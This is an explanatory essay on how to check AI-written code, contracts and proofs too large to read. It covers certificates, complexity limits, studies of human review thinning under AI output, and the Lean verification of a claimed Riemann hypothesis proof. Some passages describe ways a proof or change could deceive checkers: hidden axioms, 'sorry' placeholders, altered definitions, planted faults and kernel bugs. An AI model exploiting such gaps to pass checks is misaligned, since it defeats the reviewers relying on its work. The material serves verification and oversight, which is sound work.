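# Checking AI-Made Contracts, Software and Proofs That Are Too Large to Read

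## What does it mean to check something too large to read?

Verifying a program, a contract or a mathematical proof means establishing that it does what it should. For most of history people did this by reading. AI systems now produce all three faster than anyone can read them, and some run to millions of lines. Anyone who relies on such a text has to check it another way, by testing it, running a computer check on a proof, or handing the job to someone else, perhaps another AI system. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists worked out much of the theory of what such checks can achieve.

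### Making and checking

Checking a result can take far less work than producing it, as with factoring large numbers. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes for recovering the primes. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, printed one of these numbers, which has 270 digits, together with the two 135-digit primes he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the effort took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years. A smaller number on the list took a French and American team 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

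Anyone can confirm Weis's answer by multiplying the two primes, which takes a computer well under a thousandth of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and the challenge number ends in 391. Nobody who does the full multiplication has to trust Weis, Claude or the factoring software. Earlier the same month an engineer, Eric Lu, had factored a slightly smaller number from the list and credited "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* treated that account as dubious, but a single division confirmed that the factor was correct.

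Other results take more work to test. Claude took only several days to find and refine an improved attack on AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours validating the claim and preparing the paper, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An improved attack like this is presented as an argument that it would work, and someone has to follow that argument to check it.

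### Artefacts and specifications

An artefact is a finished thing that someone must rely on, such as a program that puts a list of payments in date order, a contract under which a mill supplies a bakery with flour, or a proof of a theorem. A specification is a statement of what the artefact should do or say. For the program, it might be "return the same payments, earliest first". For the proof, it is the statement of the theorem. For the contract, it is whatever the mill and the bakery agreed before their lawyers drafted it, which may be a page of main terms or an unwritten understanding.

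Verifying an artefact means establishing that it meets its specification, which the program must do on every list it could receive. Auditing an artefact means examining it, usually in part, for faults or breaches and reporting on it. An auditor might take 300 payments from the bakery's books and compare each with the price in the contract. Interpreting an artefact means working out what it means or requires in a given case. If the contract promises flour "every Friday" and a Friday falls on a public holiday, the parties or a judge have to decide whether those words require the mill to deliver that day.

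### Four ways to check

The oldest way to check something is to read all of it. Software teams do this through code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines to be added or removed, and the team merges it into the program once the reviewer approves. Reading time grows at least in proportion to length. At ten seconds a line, a program of a million lines would take about 2,800 hours to read, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The result also depends on the reader's knowledge and honesty, and on whether they stay attentive to the end.

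Testing and sampling check a part instead of the whole. To test a program, someone runs it on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A single test may take little time even when the program is long, but there are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10^22 years. The tester has to trust that the program behaves on the untried inputs as it did on the tried ones.

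Sampling a list works better. If a share *f* of the items is faulty and an auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of missing every faulty one is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. With one item in a hundred faulty and 300 draws, that chance is about 5 percent, whether the list has ten thousand items or ten million. But sampling usually misses rare faults. If a single item in a million is faulty, 300 draws have only a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The auditor must also be able to trust that the draw is random and that each item can be judged alone.

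Another way to check an output is to have the program supply evidence that it is correct. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes programs that return a certificate with each output, which the user can check by hand or with a simple program to confirm that the output is correct for the given input. Mehlhorn's lecture slides of the same title give an example that can be restated as a seating problem. A host wants to spread guests over two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together. If the program answers "yes, possible", it can supply the seating plan, and the host can go once down the list of quarrels to check that each pair is apart. If it answers "no", it can supply a ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Cora, and Cora with Ann. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because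 their number is odd, the last would share a table with the first, with whom they have quarrelled.

The host in this example has to trust only the argument about odd rings and the procedure for checking the list. Mehlhorn notes in other slides with the same title that one can keep the main program secret and publish only the checker. The work of checking grows with the length of the certificate, which can be as short as two primes or longer than the artefact it certifies.

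A proof can serve as a certificate for its theorem if somebody writes it out in enough detail. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check each step, and Mathlib is its main shared library of definitions and theorems. The kernel is the small program inside a proof system that accepts or rejects each logical step. Longer proofs need more checking, but each step is quick to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel took under 28 minutes to check a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

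Finally, one can delegate the checking. A company hires an auditor, a client pays a lawyer, or a programmer asks a second AI model to review the first one's work. The effort for the person who delegates hardly grows with the size of the material, because the report on a thousand-page contract can be two pages long. The delegate does the work instead, and still has to read the material, test it or check a certificate. Whoever reads the report has to trust that the delegate is competent and honest.

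Hiring several delegates helps only so far as their errors are independent. Suppose two checkers each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one fault in a hundred gets past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, which is called making correlated errors, up to one in ten can get past both, and in that worst case the second checker catches nothing the first one missed.

### Why a check can be cheap

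The class NP contains every yes-or-no question for which each "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. More exactly, a question belongs to NP if there are a polynomial-time checker *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every input *x*, the answer is yes exactly when *V* accepts *x* together with some certificate *w* of length at most *p*(|*x*|). Factoring fits this definition when phrased as the question "Does *N* have a divisor between 2 and *k*?", with the divisor as the certificate. The definition does not require a fast way to find *w*, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with its length.

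The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP can also be solved quickly, and it remains open. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue of the expected answer, "no", and OpenAI did so later the same day. The determinant of a matrix can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and the new proofs establish that this is not true of the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have regarded this result as a "warmup" for the main problem since the late 1970s. The gap between making and checking is familiar in practice, but it still lacks a general proof.

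The definition of NP is also asymmetric, because it requires a certificate only for "yes" answers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any input of a given length makes a program crash within a given number of steps. If the auditor finds such an input, anyone can quickly confirm the crash by running the program on it. If no such input exists, nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate of that fact, so an auditor who finds no fault has much less to show.

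### Why no checker works on every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves as required. His theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If somebody had a perfect checker for the property "at some point prints the word *paid*", they could use it to find out whether any program *Q* ever stops. They would disable *Q*'s printing and add a last line that prints *paid*, so that the new program prints the word if and only if *Q* stops. Turing ruled out any such test, so the checker can't exist. Similar constructions work for the other properties.

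A person can still often settle the question for one particular program. A tool can also be designed to flag every program that might misbehave, along with many harmless ones. And since a real computer has finite memory, a checker could in principle go through all the computer's possible states, though a single gigabyte has 2^8,000,000,000 of them.

Certificates avoid the limit because the checker never has to decide anything about programs in general. It receives one program and a proposed proof that this program has the property, and it checks the proof line by line to the end. Whoever made the program has to do the hard part, which is finding the proof. If the proof is faulty or missing, the checker rejects the program, so it also rejects sound programs for which nobody has found a proof.

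Proofs about a program can also be combined with checks on its output, as Mehlhorn shows with sorting. A sorting program must return the same items it received, in order. One pass through the output is enough to check the order, while it can be hard to prove that a complicated program always puts items in order. Checking that the items are the same takes as much work as sorting them, but it is usually trivial to prove that the program preserves them, for instance when it only swaps items.

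### Size and intricacy

Length alone is a poor guide to how hard an artefact is to check. Each payment in a ledger of ten million can be checked separately, so a random sample gives a fair picture of the whole. A contract of 1,000 clauses is far shorter, but a definition on page 3 can change the effect of a liability cap on page 400, and 1,000 clauses form 499,500 pairs. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the clauses has about a 1% chance of seeing both clauses in any particular conflict.

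Later steps in a proof depend on earlier ones, so one bad step can invalidate everything after it. In the classroom "proof" that 1 equals 2, the only bad step is a division by zero, so someone who checked only a sample of the steps would probably report that the proof was almost entirely correct.

Good design can reduce intricacy. Programmers divide a large program into modules that interact only through stated interfaces, so that a reviewer can judge one module at a time. A proof written for Lean's kernel goes further, with steps so small that fixed rules settle each one, given the earlier steps. This makes an intricate argument merely long for the kernel to check, but does little to help a person understand it. In theory, a formal proof can even be rewritten in a redundant form in which any error spoils a large share of the text, so that it can be checked by sampling. No comparable method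 exists for a contract in ordinary English.

### Accidental and planted faults

Sampling and testing work best when nobody has deliberately hidden the faults. A careless programmer's mistakes often affect a noticeable share of inputs, and random tests will find those that do. But someone who plants a fault can make it appear on only one input out of 2^128, and no feasible number of random tests will hit that input.

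The three-digit check on Weis's primes has the same weakness. Two numbers picked at random would almost always fail it, but a forger could choose two false factors that end in 919 and 489. Multiplying the factors in full defeats this trick, because the product must equal the challenge number, whatever the supplier intended. Random sampling offers some protection against a cheat who cannot predict the sample and needs many bad items to profit, but a seller of complex financial products, for example, may need only a few in the right places.

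### Who judges the specification

All these methods compare an artefact with a specification, but none can establish that the specification is the right one. Suppose the payments program's specification requires only that the output be in date order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and even a perfect proof of this would not help the bakery. One could check the specification against a second, broader one, but eventually a person would have to judge whether a specification describes what people want.

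This is often feasible because the specification is much shorter than the artefact. In the Riemann proof, two short files hold the entire claim and 175,185 others support it, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, a machine can confirm that the proof is valid, but a person has to read the statement to see that it means what mathematicians mean. One way to check this is to remove each condition in turn and see what changes. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

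Mathematicians had the advantage of having long agreed on what the hypothesis was. The users of a large program may have written down only a fraction of what they expect from it. If the mill and the bakery want different things, the contract itself is the only full statement of their bargain.

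## How much AI-written work can human reviewers get through?

If a specification is incomplete, a software team still relies on human reviewers to notice when the code does something nobody wanted. Since the 1970s, long before AI wrote code, researchers have measured how fast these reviewers work.

### How fast people read code

The classic figures come from IBM, in Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). He described a formal inspection in which about four people first study the code alone and then go through it together. For operating-system code, he gave rates of 125 lines an hour for the individual study and 150 for the meeting. Teams found fewer errors after about two hours but recovered after doing different work for a while, so he advised sessions of at most two hours and considered two sessions a day acceptable.

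Inspections of business programs went faster. At the insurer Aetna, a team inspected a 4,439-statement program at 539 statements an hour. The team's inspections of the design and code caught 82% of the errors found by the end of the program's first six months in use.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Reading speed affected the share of defects the developers removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Developers who read 200 lines an hour or less still missed almost half of the defects in their code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers became less effective as the amount of code under review grew. It advises reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, and no more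 than 200 to 400 lines in one review.

These figures are old, come from code that people wrote, and predate today's better review tools, but they give a sense of scale. At 300 lines an hour, a program of 100,000 lines, about the size of one compiler that AI agents have written, would take 333 hours to read. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would take one reader about 28 working years, or 57 at four hours a day. Fagan's full method takes far more work because four people each prepare for and attend the inspection meetings. It requires about 59 person-hours per thousand lines before anyone fixes an error, or some 500 working years for the Riemann proof. A large team could finish sooner, but no member would have read the whole proof.

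### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The study uses company records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when and how heavily each developer used the tools.

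The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used AI, then set the change against the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters already produced much more than their colleagues before they adopted. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while colleagues without it go from 20 to 22. The method attributes to AI only the increase from 22 to 26, which is 18%, instead of the full 30%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people adopted at different times.

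Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Together these effects multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the study's design cannot show whether AI caused it, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1 in total. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not raise their numbers by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

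The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and productive people also accumulate more AI-written code, so higher output may partly explain higher AI use. Stricter versions of the calculation gave smaller gains, one of which was not statistically significant. But 36 of the 113 developers counted as non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made, which probably makes the estimate too low. The researchers regard this company, with its unlimited budgets and many new projects, as closer to a best case than an average one. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of how much finished software reaches users.

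### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the pull requests were longer. The company handled the extra work mostly by giving reviews to AI tools.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
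| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers were reading as closely as before, they should have commented more as the volume of code grew, unless AI tools had already caught most of what they would have said. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reader may have nothing to add.

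Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Average waits across the company fell mainly because more of the work skipped this kind of review.

The evidence on review is weaker than the evidence on output because it consists of company-wide trends with no comparison group. Human review thinned as volume rose, but the trends don't show how much it would have thinned without AI.

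Elsewhere, human review of AI-written code has become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for work written by people. Evidently, some projects can maintain human review despite the volume of AI-written code.

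The GitHub figure measures only whether a person looked at the work, not how closely. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human work. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Reviewers can grow less attentive even when a project requires a human to review every change.

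### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

He et al. describe the share of the company's pull requests that merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. These figures alone don't establish that thinner review did no harm.

But the merge rate measures reviewers' decisions, and the reviewing itself changed. Suppose 10 of 100 pull requests each contain a serious fault. If careful reviewers find six of the faults and developers fix them, all 100 merge with four faults left. The merge rate is also 100% if careless reviewers find none, but all ten faults remain.

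Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. With fewer people reading the code, faults may take longer to notice and trace. The share of reverts can also fall because the number of pull requests grows faster than the number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

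The evidence from bug fixes is mixed. In the two weeks after AI-made work was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. But as AI use grew, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers had no records linking fixes to the original faults, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

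Companies could get better evidence by counting the failures that reached users, tracing each one to the change that caused it, and tracking for years how hard the code is to modify. They could also have experienced engineers slowly inspect a random sample of merged pull requests, without knowing which ones a person had reviewed. Three hundred pull requests of median size contain about 18,000 lines, which would take about 90 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Since teams may send their riskier changes to people, the fairest test would assign changes to human or automated review at random. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar audit for automated monitors, in which people examine some of the cases the monitor passed as well as those it flagged.

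### What reviewers report

Company records can't show why a reviewer approved something without commenting. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026.

Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Sixty percent said oversized pull requests had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. Asked how often they did a less thorough review than they wanted, 47% said more often and 19% said less often. More than half felt more drained by reviewing. One interviewee said hurried colleagues wanted an approval rather than a review.

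Far more respondents said it had become rarer, rather than more common, for descriptions to lack necessary context. 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. Some of the thinning at He's company may therefore have been a sensible division of labour, with software catching small errors and people considering what the change was for. But several interviewees said they had moved to larger questions because they no longer had time for the details.

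Of the respondents who had used AI review tools, 78% said the tools improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said they made reviewing faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not, and in one comparison they reported slightly more. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to the tools, so this does not show that the tools add to the load.

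Newman and colleagues got responses from only 9% of the people they contacted, and only a few hundred answered each question comparing the present with the past. Developers with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply. Still, He's team found similar pressure at a different company by counting what developers did, so the main finding does not depend on the survey alone.

### Whether the code got worse

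Code may be good even when its reviewers are overloaded. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests by five AI coding agents with 4,027 by people, all from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. He searched the added code in 8,933 of them for security smells, patterns that often go with a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

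The smell rate varied among the agents. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. But Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more places for a smell to occur. Per line, all five agents were close to the human rate.

Kraishan then followed the merged changes for 90 days, counting later edits to the file that each had altered most. He found no general increase in follow-up work, either in raw counts or relative to the number of lines changed. Claude Code's work needed the least follow-up per line changed, though this measure favors agents that submit very large changes. Reverts followed 11.5% of the human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, a coding agent from Cognition. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ clearly from the human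 rate.

This is good evidence that AI-written code is not always worse, and it shows that "AI code" is too broad a category for a manager choosing an agent. But people may have given the agents easier or better-defined tasks. A search for text patterns also misses most logic errors, such as a program charging the wrong customer. The revert figures have the weakness described above, and some of the reverts counted may have undone a different change to the same file.

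The agents in the comparison are also more than a year old. The merged work had passed whatever checks the maintainers of popular projects applied, so the results can't show what happens when a company drops many of those checks, as He's company later did. The findings are compatible, though, because AI agents can write code about as sound as human code and still produce so much that reviewers can't tell which parts are unsound.

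### Why unfamiliar work is hard to judge

Programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves usually have to understand it first, or the change will not work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that when an AI-written change has passed its automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it, and nothing objective shows whether the reviewer understood it.

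Reviewers are also poor judges of their own understanding. Psychologists have found that people think they know how a sewing machine or a can opener works until someone asks them to explain it. Spinellis suggests that the same illusion affects people reading code, who may follow each line without understanding how the parts interact.

The way the code looks can make this worse. Human programmers often make mistakes that a colleague can spot by thinking about the problem differently. A language model produces likely-looking text, so its faulty code tends to resemble correct code. In the survey, 40% of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common and 26% said less common. The blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed contain many similar complaints, and also accounts from reviewers who read AI code more closely because they distrust AI. All of this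 is argument and recollection, and the researchers offer their account as a theory to test. A direct test would measure how often reviewers catch equally serious faults in human and AI code.

Reviewers can also rely less on the author. They used to read a trusted colleague's work less closely than a beginner's, but that colleague may now submit code that an AI agent wrote and nobody checked. If a line looks odd, there may be no one who can explain it. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of developers said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this had become rarer. When the author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to work out what it was for before judging whether it is right.

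Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and therefore check less. It can lead a reviewer to accept a bad suggestion because a machine made it, such as a routine that duplicates an existing one, or to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag, such as missing error-handling code. The second mistake matters when an automated reviewer has already checked most pull requests, because a human reviewer may take the absence of a comment as a sign that the code is safe. In the survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

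### What makes people check more

Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. They engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher. Explanations are useful mainly when they make an answer easier to check. A reviewer learns little from a paragraph saying that a refund program works. If they can run a test refund in a few seconds, they can see whether it is handled correctly, though they still have to consider which refunds the test doesn't cover.

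Another approach is to interrupt reviewers before they approve work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people, using measures such as having them give their own answer before seeing the AI system's. According to Jarmak, these measures reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, while explanations had not reduced it. Participants liked the most effective measures least, so a company that judges them by user satisfaction may remove the ones that work. The measures mostly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

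For code, Jarmak suggests asking the reviewer which access rule has changed and which refused request shows that the rule still holds. These questions are harder to answer without reading the code than "Have you reviewed this?" In a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but not more frequent. Software reviewers may behave differently, but 41% of those in the survey felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

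The survey's respondents favoured shifting work from reviewers back to authors. Asked to pick the two most helpful measures, 27% chose having authors review their own pull requests before submitting them, by hand or with an AI tool, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent. These figures reflect opinions and don't show whether either measure reduces faults. When authors review by hand, though, at least one person has to read the code before a colleague is asked to approve it.

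Even if such measures doubled careful reading speed, one person would still need 14 working years to read 17 million lines. Most teams have to choose what to read, and a few companies have stopped asking people to review code at all. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they examined within a pull request, and 36% said they judged the risk of a change to decide how closely to review it. A one-line edit to the rule about who may approve payments can do more damage than a thousand new lines in an unused report.

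## Can a computer check stand in for reading a proof?

Software teams can choose which changes to read closely. Mathematicians have less choice, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. For about fifty years, they have turned to computers when a proof was too much for readers to check.

### Proofs that referees could not finish

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer took more than a thousand hours to check them. Referees could study the reduction, but nobody could repeat the computer's part by hand.

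In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the conjecture that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. His proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees spent years on it, then reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations.

Mathematicians later removed these doubts by rewriting both proofs in languages that, like Lean, let a computer check every step. They finished rewriting the four-colour proof in 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the Kepler proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI has since made this kind of translation much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line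 Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days to generate.

### The Riemann release

All three of those theorems already had a written proof when the translation began, but the Riemann hypothesis did not. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude, together with 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

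Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. The communities that develop the Lean language and its library, Mathlib, certified the Riemann hypothesis proof the next day. They organised their certificate around four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves the one that was stated? And is the proof sound, or does it take advantage of a bug in the checker?

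Buzzard wrote his questions with AI-made proofs in mind. Lean's reference manual is similarly cautious, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", meaning code that may be an attempt to trick the user.

### The statement

Buzzard gives a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state something false. They assert that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the lines as a meaningful statement, though a mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake by reading them. Even if everyone missed it, Lean would reject any attempted proof, because the statement is false. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. If a version of Fermat's theorem covered only *n* = 3, it could be proved, and no program would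 detect that the statement was too weak.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ. For numbers *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is two lines long. It means that every complex number at which ζ equals zero has a real part of ½, leaving aside the number 1 and the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on).

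The statement has to leave out the negative even numbers because ζ is zero at all of them and their real parts are not ½. Artificial Wasteland traces how 1 came to be excluded too. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1. But every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and since Lean defines 1/0 as 0, Mathlib's ζ(1) is about −0.977. When the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, he had not excluded 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. Because it isn't 0, Lean can prove that the versions with and without the extra condition are equivalent.

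So a reader of the proof has two lines to judge instead of 17 million, but those lines use the word "riemannZeta", which rests on further definitions. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a file containing only the release's five headline statements and the Mathlib material they depend on. It has 51,692 declarations, compared with about 1.5 million in the file for the full proof. Nobody reread all of those 51,692 declarations in November. People trust them because specialists reviewed them as they entered Mathlib, and because others have since used them successfully. For instance, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that built the theory of ζ and related functions and used it to prove a classic theorem about prime numbers. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof.

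Readers can also avoid the definition of ζ altogether. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing Lean proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. The inequality is that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the divisors of *n* add up to less than *e*^γ × *n* × ln ln *n*, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,878. The inequality narrowly fails at 5,040, where the sum is 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237. Someone who knows nothing about complex numbers can understand this statement.

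Other statements require much more reading. According to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

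This evidence rules out only some mistakes. If a wrong definition in the library had left one of the exceptional groups off the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would only become easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the mistake.

### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a proof, it turns the source code into a long series of elementary logical steps for the kernel to check. Compiling a proof can require a large computer, even though it involves no mathematical judgement. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled.

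Dozens of people reported that the Riemann proof's library compiled. They also obtained the same export file, a raw record of the proof's logical steps. Sutherland's copy is about 62 gigabytes. The file contains no code that could run and interfere with a checker, so the later checks used it instead of the source.

Sutherland ran his checks with the coding agent Claude Code, and so did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Using an agent is not a weakness here, because nobody has to rely on its report of the result. Sutherland published the files and commands, Rubinstein published his scripts, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work without an AI system.

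### Comparing the theorem with the statement

Code can compile and still prove something other than what its readers expect. Its author might quietly change a definition, so that the words "Riemann hypothesis" refer to something trivial. They might also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or fill a gap in the proof with the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean treat the missing part as proved.

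The communities guarded against this with a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, Comparator and a mode of the proof checker con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library exactly matches the one in the file. Sutherland found that the library's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one and that the headline theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

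A mismatch can also be innocent. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed it did.

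### Faults in the checkers

The remaining worry is that the kernel itself might accept a bad step, as Lean's did in July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language.

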